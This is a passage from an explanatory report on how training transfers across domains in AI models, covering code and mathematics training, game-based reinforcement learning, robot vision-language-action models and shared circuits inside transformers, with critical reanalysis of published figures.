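In a further experiment, they trained a simple classifier to recognise text laid out like code and used it to select mathematics documents. The selected documents tended to be long, with indented steps and many symbols. Replacing other mathematics data with these documents raised the average mathematics score by 17.6% and lowered programming scores by only about 1%. When code helps reasoning, perhaps it does so because it sets out steps explicitly, which other text can also do.

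The effect of code also differs between kinds of common sense. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Billion-parameter models trained on more code tended to score worse on two tests of physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and better on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Social reasoning is closer to persuasion than anything else tested in these experiments, but a correlation of 0.51 across nine mixtures could easily be due to chance.

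### Mathematics by imitation and by reinforcement

Pretraining mixes many subjects, so the effect of each is hard to separate. A cleaner experiment is to train a pretrained model further on mathematics alone and check what else changes. Maggie Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Transferability Index.

The researchers first audited more than 20 downloadable models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Models tuned with RL consistently transferred more of their mathematical gains to other tasks than models tuned with SFT, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Because these models also differed in many other ways, the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by both methods. For SFT, a larger model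 wrote worked solutions, and the copy learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. For RL, the copy wrote its own solutions, and a grader checked only the final answer.

The index starts from the relative gain on each test, which is the new score minus the old score, divided by the old score. It then compares the average gain outside mathematics with the average gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = (mean relative gain elsewhere ÷ mean relative gain in mathematics) × 100

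These are the scores for the copy trained with RL:

| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| **Mean for mathematics** | | | **176%** |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
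| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |
| **Mean for other reasoning** | | | **148%** |

Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of about 84%, but the paper reports 79.6. It also reports an average of 60.0 for the four "after" scores outside mathematics, which actually average 51.0.

A larger problem is that most of the 84% comes from one planning test, ACPBench. Without it, the mean gain outside mathematics is 26% and the index falls to about 15%. ACPBench also inflates the index of the copy that imitated long worked solutions. That copy got worse at programming and medicine, yet its index, calculated the same way, is about 86%, slightly higher than the RL copy's. Without ACPBench, it is just below zero.

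The low starting score on ACPBench is probably a poor measure of planning ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same untrained model, where Huan and colleagues recorded 10.7. Differences in how the two groups posed the questions or read the answers seem a more likely cause than a difference in ability.

The index is also unstable when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, improved only slightly at mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741%, by far the highest of the three.

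Reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics alone raised the model's programming score by 11 points and its science score by 15. On four tests that need little reasoning, the copy of the model trained with RL improved slightly on three and by 18 points on the fourth, a test of conversation. The copy trained to imitate long solutions got worse on all four, and its score on HaluEval, a test of spotting false claims, fell from 35.7 to 2.3.

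Huan and colleagues attribute this difference to how much each method changes the network. They measured how far its internal activity moved during training. On mathematics and other reasoning tasks, it moved about half as far under RL as in the copy that imitated long solutions. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the distances were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, while the scores went in opposite directions, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference in those scores.

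### The same problems with a different model

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models for 200 steps on the same set of about 48,000 mathematics problems. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers then tested both models on 14 tasks outside mathematics. On eight of these tasks, one model improved and the other got worse.

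| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
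| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

This contrast supports only limited conclusions. Gemma improved much less at mathematics than Qwen, so it had less improvement to transfer, and a few of the changes in the opposite direction are smaller than one point. The models also come from different companies and started at different stages of training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

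In the 2025 experiment, RL on these problems slightly improved Qwen's ability to follow instructions and spot false claims, but in the 2026 experiment both got worse by more than six points. The claim that RL protects a model's other abilities therefore holds only in part, even for Qwen, whose results first supported it.

SFT did more damage in both models. Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tasks and Qwen on ten. Some of this is probably a change in how the models answer more than a loss of knowledge. HaluEval requires a yes or a no, so random guesses would be right about half the time. Both models scored exactly zero on it after SFT, so they must have stopped answering in the required form.

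The same can happen under RL. In one ToolUse question, the correct response to a request for five facts about axolotls is a single call to a fact-finding tool. Qwen made that call correctly before training on mathematics. Afterward, it made the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, and the grader marked the response wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems, again for 200 steps. It did better at both programming and mathematics than the copy trained on mathematics alone, scoring 46.2 against 33.1 on AIME 2024 and 25.1 against 17.7 on OMEGA, another mathematics test. Because both copies trained for the same number of steps, the programming problems replaced some of the mathematics, so this looks like positive transfer from code to mathematics. However, this is only one pair of runs, and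 they may have used different amounts of computation, because a step takes longer when the model writes longer answers.

### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a simple account of what RL changes. In their account, a language model answers a question by first selecting a strategy, such as deriving the answer algebraically or checking every case, and then carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely. When a new task resembles the training problems, the model also becomes more likely to use those strategies there, whether or not they suit the task.

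They prove a formula for what happens when training runs its full course. For a given new task, the "favoured" strategies are those that worked on the most training problems, with more weight on problems that resemble the task. Then:

chance of a valid strategy after RL = (original probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) ÷ (original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a model facing a new task derives the answer 40% of the time, checks every case 20%, recalls a similar example 30% and asks a question 10% (these numbers are invented). Training on mathematics favours the first two approaches, which together had a 60% probability.

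| Strategies that work on the new task | Chance of using one before RL | Chance after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving | 40% | 67% |
| Checking cases or recalling an example | 50% | 33% |
| Recalling an example or asking a question | 40% | 0% |

In the first row, the model gets better at a task it never practised without learning a new way to solve it. The last row might describe a negotiation, where deriving the answer is useless and the model has stopped doing what would have helped.

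Under the same theory, SFT reinforces only the strategies that appear in the worked solutions, even if others would also have reached the answer. That leaves fewer strategies for other tasks, so forgetting should be more common. The effect also depends on whether the teacher's strategies suit the student. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, which may be why imitating them harmed Gemma more.

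To look for the predicted shift, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after RL. Another language model then sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy absent from all 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new or too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

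The formula cannot settle whether RL creates new strategies, because the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start. It shows only that RL can produce transfer and forgetting without creating any new ones.

### One attempt or a thousand

A model that rarely uses a good strategy may still find it if it tries often enough. Researchers measure this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing strategies more likely, Pass@1 can rise a lot while Pass@1024 barely changes. Pass@1024 can also fall if training suppresses some rare but useful strategies.

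Cheng and colleagues measured both before and after RL on mathematics. In BoxNet, the only planning task here, the model has to move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test | Model | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
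| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The two AIME results are hardly distinguishable from chance variation. Each set has 30 questions, and the fall on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The BoxNet changes are larger. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards, although it was trained only on mathematics.

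Gemma may have acquired a new skill, or it may already have been able to solve the puzzle on rare occasions, which the theory allows. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Either way, an evaluator who had tested Gemma on this puzzle before the mathematics training would have reported that it could not solve it.

The gap between one attempt and many also matters for dangerous skills. Pass@1024 is more relevant for some attacks because a hacker who can retry unnoticed needs to succeed only once, whereas a persuader who has offended someone may not get a second try.

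The researchers also tested whether early results predict later ones by fitting curves to scores from the first 200 training steps and forecasting scores up to step 350. The forecasts worked well for mathematics and less reliably for programming and planning. So a developer who can predict how good a model will become at the subject it trains on may be less able to predict its performance in other subjects.

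### Puzzles, programs and larger models

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, compared mathematics, code and logic puzzles more evenly. They used RL to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on one domain at a time. The "base" version had only been pretrained, while the "instruct" version had also learned to follow requests. Their two mathematics datasets were a set of general problems and CountDown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The table gives average scores.

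| Starting version | Training | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Base | General mathematics | 29.8 | 60.6 | 24.1 |
| Base | CountDown | 52.4 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Instruct | None | 35.6 | 72.9 | 20.8 |
| Instruct | General mathematics | 39.3 | 65.8 | 27.3 |
| Instruct | CountDown | 53.1 | 70.5 | 26.8 |

Mathematics training improved the puzzle average and lowered the programming average in every case. After the base version trained on general mathematics, its score rose from 70 to 82 on one programming test, HumanEval, and fell from 65 to 39 on the other, MBPP, whereas a loss of general programming ability should have lowered both.

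The puzzle gains are also less impressive than they look, because much of what the base version gained may have been the ability to follow a puzzle's instructions and give a usable answer. Its score on a set of logic-grid puzzles rose from 0.27 to 21.5 after training on general mathematics, and to 31.2 after training on code instead. The instruct version scored 31.5 with no extra training, and mathematics training made it slightly worse. The other puzzle test, in which the solver works out who is lying, is better evidence of transfer, because mathematics training raised the instruct version's score from 10 to about 25.

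Training the base version only on the puzzles about liars also raised its MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4, close to the 69.0 that the instruct version scored without this training. Code training improved the instruct version on most tasks outside programming but made the base version worse on most of them. Li and colleagues found that code training had made the base version's output more rigid, and the grader often could not extract an answer from it.

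All these models are small. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested larger ones in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* and did not find more transfer, even though tasks interfere with each other less in larger networks. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each run three times. Larger models learned mathematics more efficiently, and the improvement extended to mathematics tests kept out of training. Scores in programming and science improved only marginally, and the larger models got worse at logic-grid puzzles.

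### Training on games

Some of the strongest evidence for broad transfer comes from games. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) describes more than 360 game tasks that language models can play through text. Each turn, the model sees the position as a grid of symbols with a legend and chooses a named action. The games include puzzles, mazes and survival games, so the model has to deal with consequences many moves later.

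The researchers trained one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with RL on 100 of these tasks together. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems it had not trained on. It scored 63.5%, higher than both the original model and copies trained on mathematics or code.

This is positive transfer, but it does not show that training on games improves reasoning in general more than training on mathematics does. Reasoning Gym includes BoxNet, the box-moving task, and other such problems may also resemble the games more than a proof. The game-trained copy also practised 100 different tasks. Under Baxter's theory, we would expect training on many tasks to produce more reusable features than training on one, whatever the tasks are. A copy trained on 100 kinds of mathematics problem might have done as well.

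Other game studies have found transfer to tasks that differ from the training games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite one in which RL on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on planning and online shopping tasks, and another in which training on arcade games improved reasoning about images.

Training a model to imitate single games gives less consistent results. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of a model for each of 15 roles in nine word and grid games, with 585 transcripts of successful play per copy. Training on a text adventure helped with both roles in Codenames, a game of word clues, but every copy trained on something else did worse at the adventure than the original model. In a few cases, a copy trained on a different game outscored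 the copy trained for the role being tested. For example, the copy trained to answer yes or no in a guessing game scored 0.50 as the guesser in Codenames, while the copy trained as the guesser scored 0.22. Each role had only about 20 test games, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether two games that changed the network's weights in similar ways would help each other. The similarity of the changes could be used to tell which game and role a copy had practised, but it was almost useless for predicting transfer. As with the vision tasks of Standley and colleagues, the only reliable way to find out whether training would transfer was to train the network and test it.

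### Why the results disagree

Differences in the starting model explain much of the disagreement. Positive results are most common in models that have only been pretrained, which may be able to solve a problem but still ramble or ignore the requested format. Almost any RL with a strict grader can teach such a model to finish its reasoning and state an answer, which improves its scores on many tests. A model that has already learned to do this has less to gain. Gemma and the instruct version of Qwen2.5 fit this pattern, though the instruct version's gain on the puzzles about liars shows that something else can transfer too.

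The remaining transfer seems to depend on whether the two tasks reward the same way of working. Mathematics, contest programming and logic puzzles all reward long chains of explicit steps, and most of the credible gains are between these tasks. Losses are common on tasks that call for a short answer, a precise format or a single action. This pattern fits the account of Cheng and colleagues, but their theory is hard to use for predicting transfer because nobody has a list of the strategies a real task requires.

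Training on varied tasks also seems to help. The 100 game tasks produced better transfer than mathematics or code alone, and adding programming to mathematics improved both. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the base version's programming score fell to 29.6 after training on CountDown alone, but only to 64.2 after training on CountDown and general mathematics problems together. Training on many kinds of task at once should therefore produce more transfer and less forgetting than most of these experiments found.

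None of the RL experiments used a leading commercial model. The largest network had 72 billion parameters, and most had between 4 billion and 14 billion. Leading models have already learned to follow instructions and format their answers, so further training on mathematics cannot give them that benefit again. But their developers can run far more than 200 steps of RL, which leaves more time for new strategies to appear. The experiments also do not measure how going from expert to superhuman skill in mathematics affects performance in other domains, since none of the models came close to that range.

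## Web knowledge in robot control

Robot control is a test of transfer between domains that differ much more than mathematics and programming do. Knowledge from text and pictures on the web has to help a model produce motor commands, but very little on the web records which commands would make a particular arm pick up a particular cup.

### From camera image to movement

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text that can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. They train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by people steering a robot remotely. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", with the movements that followed. The resulting vision-language-action model receives images and an instruction, outputs a movement, and repeats this with new images until the task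 is done.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 outputs movements in the same way as words. At each step, the network produces eight whole numbers (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023, *RT-2*). One indicates whether to stop, three specify how the gripper shifts, three how it rotates, and one how far open it is. Each number except the stop signal selects one of 256 equal intervals within a fixed range. If the range for a sideways shift were 20 centimetres (an invented figure), each interval would be about 0.8 millimetres.

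Because each of these numbers is just another token, the researchers could train a vision-language model to control a robot without adding any new parameters. Answers and movements now have the same format, which removes what Cody and Beling call a difference of structure, but the two kinds of data still have almost nothing else in common.

The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, could choose a movement only one to three times a second. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, attaches a smaller network, called an "action expert", to its main network to generate continuous motion. In its 2026 model, π0.7, the main network has 4 billion parameters and the action expert has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

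### What web pretraining gave RT-2

Brohan and colleagues tested RT-2 in about 6,000 trials. Its robot data came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen and covered seven skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. The researchers built one version on the vision-language model PaLI-X and another on PaLM-E, and compared both with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter network that learned from the same robot data but did not start from a vision-language model. The table shows success rates.

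| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion parameters) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| New objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| All new objects, backgrounds and places | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions with concepts absent from the robot data | 17% | 60% | 40% |

The last row includes instructions such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or an apple to the "vaso verde" (Spanish for "green glass"). RT-2 had learned how to pick up an apple and put it down from the robot data, and what the words and pictures meant from web data.

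RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on the instructions from training. This suggests that web knowledge didn't improve movements the robots had already practised, although a score of 92% leaves little room for improvement.

RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, so the table can't separate the effect of web data from the effect of size. The researchers therefore trained further versions of the PaLI-X model, and tested them on new objects, backgrounds and places:

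| Parameters | Web pretraining | Web data kept in the mix during robot training | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | No | No | 9% |
| 5 billion | Yes | No | 42% |
| 5 billion | Yes | Yes | 44% |
| 55 billion | Yes | No | 52% |
| 55 billion | Yes | Yes | 62% |

Web pretraining added 33 percentage points at 5 billion parameters, but the baseline, a network of the same size trained only on robot data, was weak. It probably had far too many weights to learn well from that data, since the smaller RT-1 scored 32% without starting from a vision-language model. The pretrained 5-billion-parameter model beat RT-1 by 10 points, and the best version of the 55-billion-parameter model beat it by 30. A developer without web data would have chosen something like RT-1, so these smaller gains are a better estimate of the combined benefit of web pretraining and the larger model size it makes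 usable.

The researchers kept web data in the training mix to prevent forgetting. This raised the larger model's success rate by 10 points. In the smaller model, it raised success on easier new objects from 24% to 60% but lowered success against harder new backgrounds from 50% to 29%. Each instruction was run only one to five times, so the individual scores are noisy.

The PaLM-E version of RT-2 succeeded in 35% of attempts at instructions involving arithmetic, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, compared with 25% for the PaLI-X version. Brohan and colleagues credit PaLM-E's pretraining, which made it better at calculation. But there were only four such instructions, with five attempts at each, so the difference is seven successes against five, which is too small to be direct evidence that mathematical skill transfers to robots.

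The researchers report that RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. A version trained to write a short plan before acting could identify a rock as an improvised hammer, but picking up the rock required only the kind of grasping it had been trained to do. RT-2 did poorly at gripping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding towels. In a separate set-up for pushing objects around a table, a smaller version correctly moved to the pen it was told to push, but the pen rolled off the table.

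### Pooling data from many robots

If web data cannot supply movements, data from other robots might. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They converted the commands for the arms in their experiments to one format, with seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. Some laboratories had recorded positions and others speeds, and the researchers did not correct for this, so the same seven numbers could make two robots move quite differently.

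Models that used the RT-1 and RT-2 designs and were trained on data from nine kinds of robot arm could outperform models trained only on data from the test setting. This is positive transfer from one robot body to another. Most of the recorded skills involved picking things up and putting them down, so the data was less useful for tasks such as folding a towel.

### Protecting what the model already knew

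Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that a model trained on a mixture of robot recordings, web data and descriptions of household subtasks could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. A new home changes the furniture, objects and lighting all at once, and web pretraining had helped RT-2 handle these differences.

Training a model to control a robot can also damage what it learned from the web. An action expert starts with random weights, so early in training its errors are a poor guide to how the main network should change. Updating the main network on those errors can overwrite its knowledge of objects and language. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) prevents this by blocking the action expert's gradients before they reach the main network. The main network still learns about control because it is also trained to predict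 movements as tokens. This method blocks more than the gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues, which removes only the part of a gradient that conflicts with another task.

The paper compares several models on a table-clearing task. The company's original model, π0, had an action expert without this protection and followed instructions poorly. π0-FAST, which produced its movements as tokens, followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish the task. The protected model followed instructions well and trained as quickly as π0-FAST. Training it on vision-language data alongside the robot data also helped. The loss in π0 was therefore at least partly due to interference, which developers can reduce without giving up fast, continuous motion.

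### Learning from people and from other bodies

Brohan and colleagues had suggested that videos of people might give robots new skills, but such videos contain no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested the idea by varying the number of scenes, tasks and robots in a model's pretraining data, then training the model further with and without recordings of people. The tests used four kinds of situation that only the human recordings covered. These recordings began to help once the robot data were diverse enough, and could then nearly double performance.

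The researchers argue that a model trained on enough different robots represents an action independently of the body performing it, so it can treat a human arm as another body. Baxter's theory would lead us to expect this, because features learned from many related tasks should suit a new one. A failed transfer experiment may therefore reflect the narrowness of the earlier training more than the distance between the two domains.

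Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, could reason in words before acting and divide a long task into shorter pieces. It also reports that a method called "motion transfer" let the model carry motions learned on one robot over to another without specialising for each new body. Motor skill can therefore transfer when the source data contains it, but photographs and captions contain very little.

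### The systems of 2026

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. According to The Decoder, the company says this single model folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes as well as its earlier specialist models, each tuned with reinforcement learning. π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as experienced remote operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

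Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was a harder test. π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when a person gave it the steps one by one, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The model could evidently make the movements but usually failed to put them in the right order, which a language model of its size could probably have written out. This resembles Ma and Narayanan's finding that a network may have two skills without being able to combine them. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, instead blames some failures on the people instructing the model.

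It is also hard to know how new the task was. The company found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as some from a public dataset. In the public recordings, The Decoder saw an arm open an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. The company calls these episodes quite different from the test, but concedes that nobody can be certain which tasks are new in a dataset this large.

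DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses separate models for planning and movement. A reasoning model called ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps and checks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, that hears a single instruction, walks to a table, picks up a watering can and places it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller version of the system can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

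Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the success rates that DeepMind published. The results for five-fingered hands come from an Apollo humanoid, and the results for grippers come from a pair of Franka arms.

| Task | Hardware | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five-fingered hand | 44% |
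| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | Five-fingered hand | 32% |
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| General picking and placing | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb results are the most informative because both tasks involve the same object and an equally simple instruction. A failure to recognise the bulb or understand the request therefore can't explain the 56-point difference. Screwing a bulb in is a harder movement, because the robot has to line up the threads and keep them aligned while turning the bulb.

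The planning model is also weak at tracking a robot's progress through a task. It correctly identified which fifth of the task the robot had reached 57.4% of the time, where random guessing would get about 20%. It was much better at identifying when an action should end, with 91.3% accuracy.

In November 2026, DeepMind followed this with Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model succeeded 30–100% more often than the previous version, depending on the kind of task, and worked 20–30% faster. In two Mercedes-Benz factories, Apollo 2 robots took loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, with a success rate of 96%.

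### The distance from human skill

In July, Parada wrote that DeepMind was still working towards the precision and speed of human dexterity. On its product page for the next version, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no figures to support it. If the reported gains are relative, even the largest would raise the score for screwing in a light bulb from 36% to 72%, and most adults would expect to do better.

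The factory result is closer to human skill, but РБК-Украина's *Роботы осваивают человеческую моторику* notes that people make almost no mistakes at such repetitive work. A robot with a 96% success rate fails once in 25 attempts. If it couldn't correct its errors, it would finish a job of ten such steps only 66% of the time. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada adds that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at a few tasks and competence across many.

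π0.7's T-shirt result doesn't show human-level folding, because the people it matched were operating an unfamiliar robot, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

### What crossed the gap

Recognition and language transfer most reliably from the web to robots. In the ablations, RT-2 performed very poorly with unfamiliar objects and surroundings when it had no web pretraining. The ordering of steps transfers less reliably. DeepMind uses a dedicated reasoning model for it, and π0.7 mostly failed to order the steps for the air fryer. Dexterity, force control and speed have hardly transferred at all. The ablations are weaker evidence for this, because Brohan and colleagues left the practised tasks out of them. Stronger evidence is that RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on those tasks and made no movements that were missing from its robot data.

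Knowledge can therefore transfer between distant domains without bringing the same level of skill. Gemini reached a gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics a year before Gemini Robotics 2 failed in nearly two-thirds of its attempts to screw in a light bulb. The two are different networks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows how unevenly skilled one company's models can be even when they share much of the same research and data. A model that became superhuman at mathematics might similarly bring useful knowledge to a distant task and still perform it worse than an ordinary person.

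We should be careful about extending this from robot control to hacking or persuasion. The web contains almost no motor commands, but it does contain working exploits and complete arguments, which are examples of the skills themselves. A language model may therefore learn more of these skills along with the knowledge.

### Are robot data the real limit?

Many roboticists would attribute these failures to a shortage of data. Brohan and colleagues blamed RT-2's lack of new movements on the narrow range of skills in its recordings, and O'Neill and colleagues pointed out that even the largest robot datasets were a fraction of the size of those for images and text.

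The strongest results in favour of this view come from Generalist, a company whose strategy depends almost entirely on collecting more physical data. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's GEN-1 model, trained after it had collected more than 500,000 hours of data, averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous generation. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds after a single demonstration, with no change to its weights. In one test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. Generalist compares a demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so most of the skill must come from the earlier physical training.

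The data explanation seems largely right, so robotics is poor evidence for a permanent barrier around motor skill. But it also implies that robots become dexterous by training on physical tasks, and that web knowledge helps them apply what they have practised. A clearer test would be to train two networks on Generalist's full collection, one with web pretraining and one without, and compare how well they screw in light bulbs. Ben-David and colleagues' theory predicts that web pretraining would help less with so much target data.

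General models can also help produce the missing data. Infobae reports that DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, its leading general model, to turn camera recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulated trials and to help researchers work out from video why a robot had failed. This is an early form of construction, in which a model's existing skills help build new skills, though DeepMind's researchers still directed the work.

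## Shared circuits inside networks

The experiments described so far measure transfer by changing a network's training and comparing its scores. Researchers can also examine the inside of a trained network to check whether it uses the same parts for two skills. If it does, training that improves those parts for one skill might improve the other as well.

### How to find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total for each token, which later layers take as input.

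To find a circuit, researchers change one component at a time and measure what happens to the answer. Suppose a model correctly completes "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". One way to find the heads responsible is called activation patching:

1. Run the model on this prompt and on a second one in which Matthew gives the ring, so that the right answer is "Robert". Record the output of every component both times.
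2. Run the first prompt again, but replace one head's output with its recorded output from the second prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's preference for "Matthew" over "Robert" falls. A large fall means that the head matters for this task.
4. Repeat this for every head, and keep those with the largest effects.

An attention head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these effects by changing the head's output along one chosen connection while holding the other later components at their original values. Researchers use it to work backwards from the answer, one stage at a time. Ablation is a cruder test that removes a component's output altogether.

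The best-known circuit found this way is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes in detail. If a story has mentioned "Ms Kowalczyk" once and the current token is "Ms", the circuit makes "Kowalczyk" more likely to come next. It needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Kowalczyk" carries the mark "Ms". The later head attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token, "Ms", and copies "Kowalczyk" into the prediction.

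This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the same two heads can complete a surname, a line of code or a sequence that never occurred in training. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn to predict artificial sequences from the prompt alone. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while ablating the same number of other heads, picked at random, had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to do part of the task.

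The induction head is general enough that, once it forms, every task that depends on repeating earlier patterns can improve at about the same time. But copying a pattern, such as a surname, is a very basic ability and falls far short of what hacking requires.

### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

Larger circuits can also serve more than one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task above with a colour task in GPT2-Medium, a small and now very old language model. In the colour task, the model has to give the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

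In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. "Inhibition" heads use this to steer later heads away from Robert, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name into the prediction. In the colour task, heads also start by detecting a repeated word, the object in the question, and mover heads finish by copying a word from the list. Between these steps, a different group of heads carries information about which object the question concerns. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both.

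GPT2-Medium favoured the right name every time but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their effect over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to focus on the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the probability of whatever it focuses on. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

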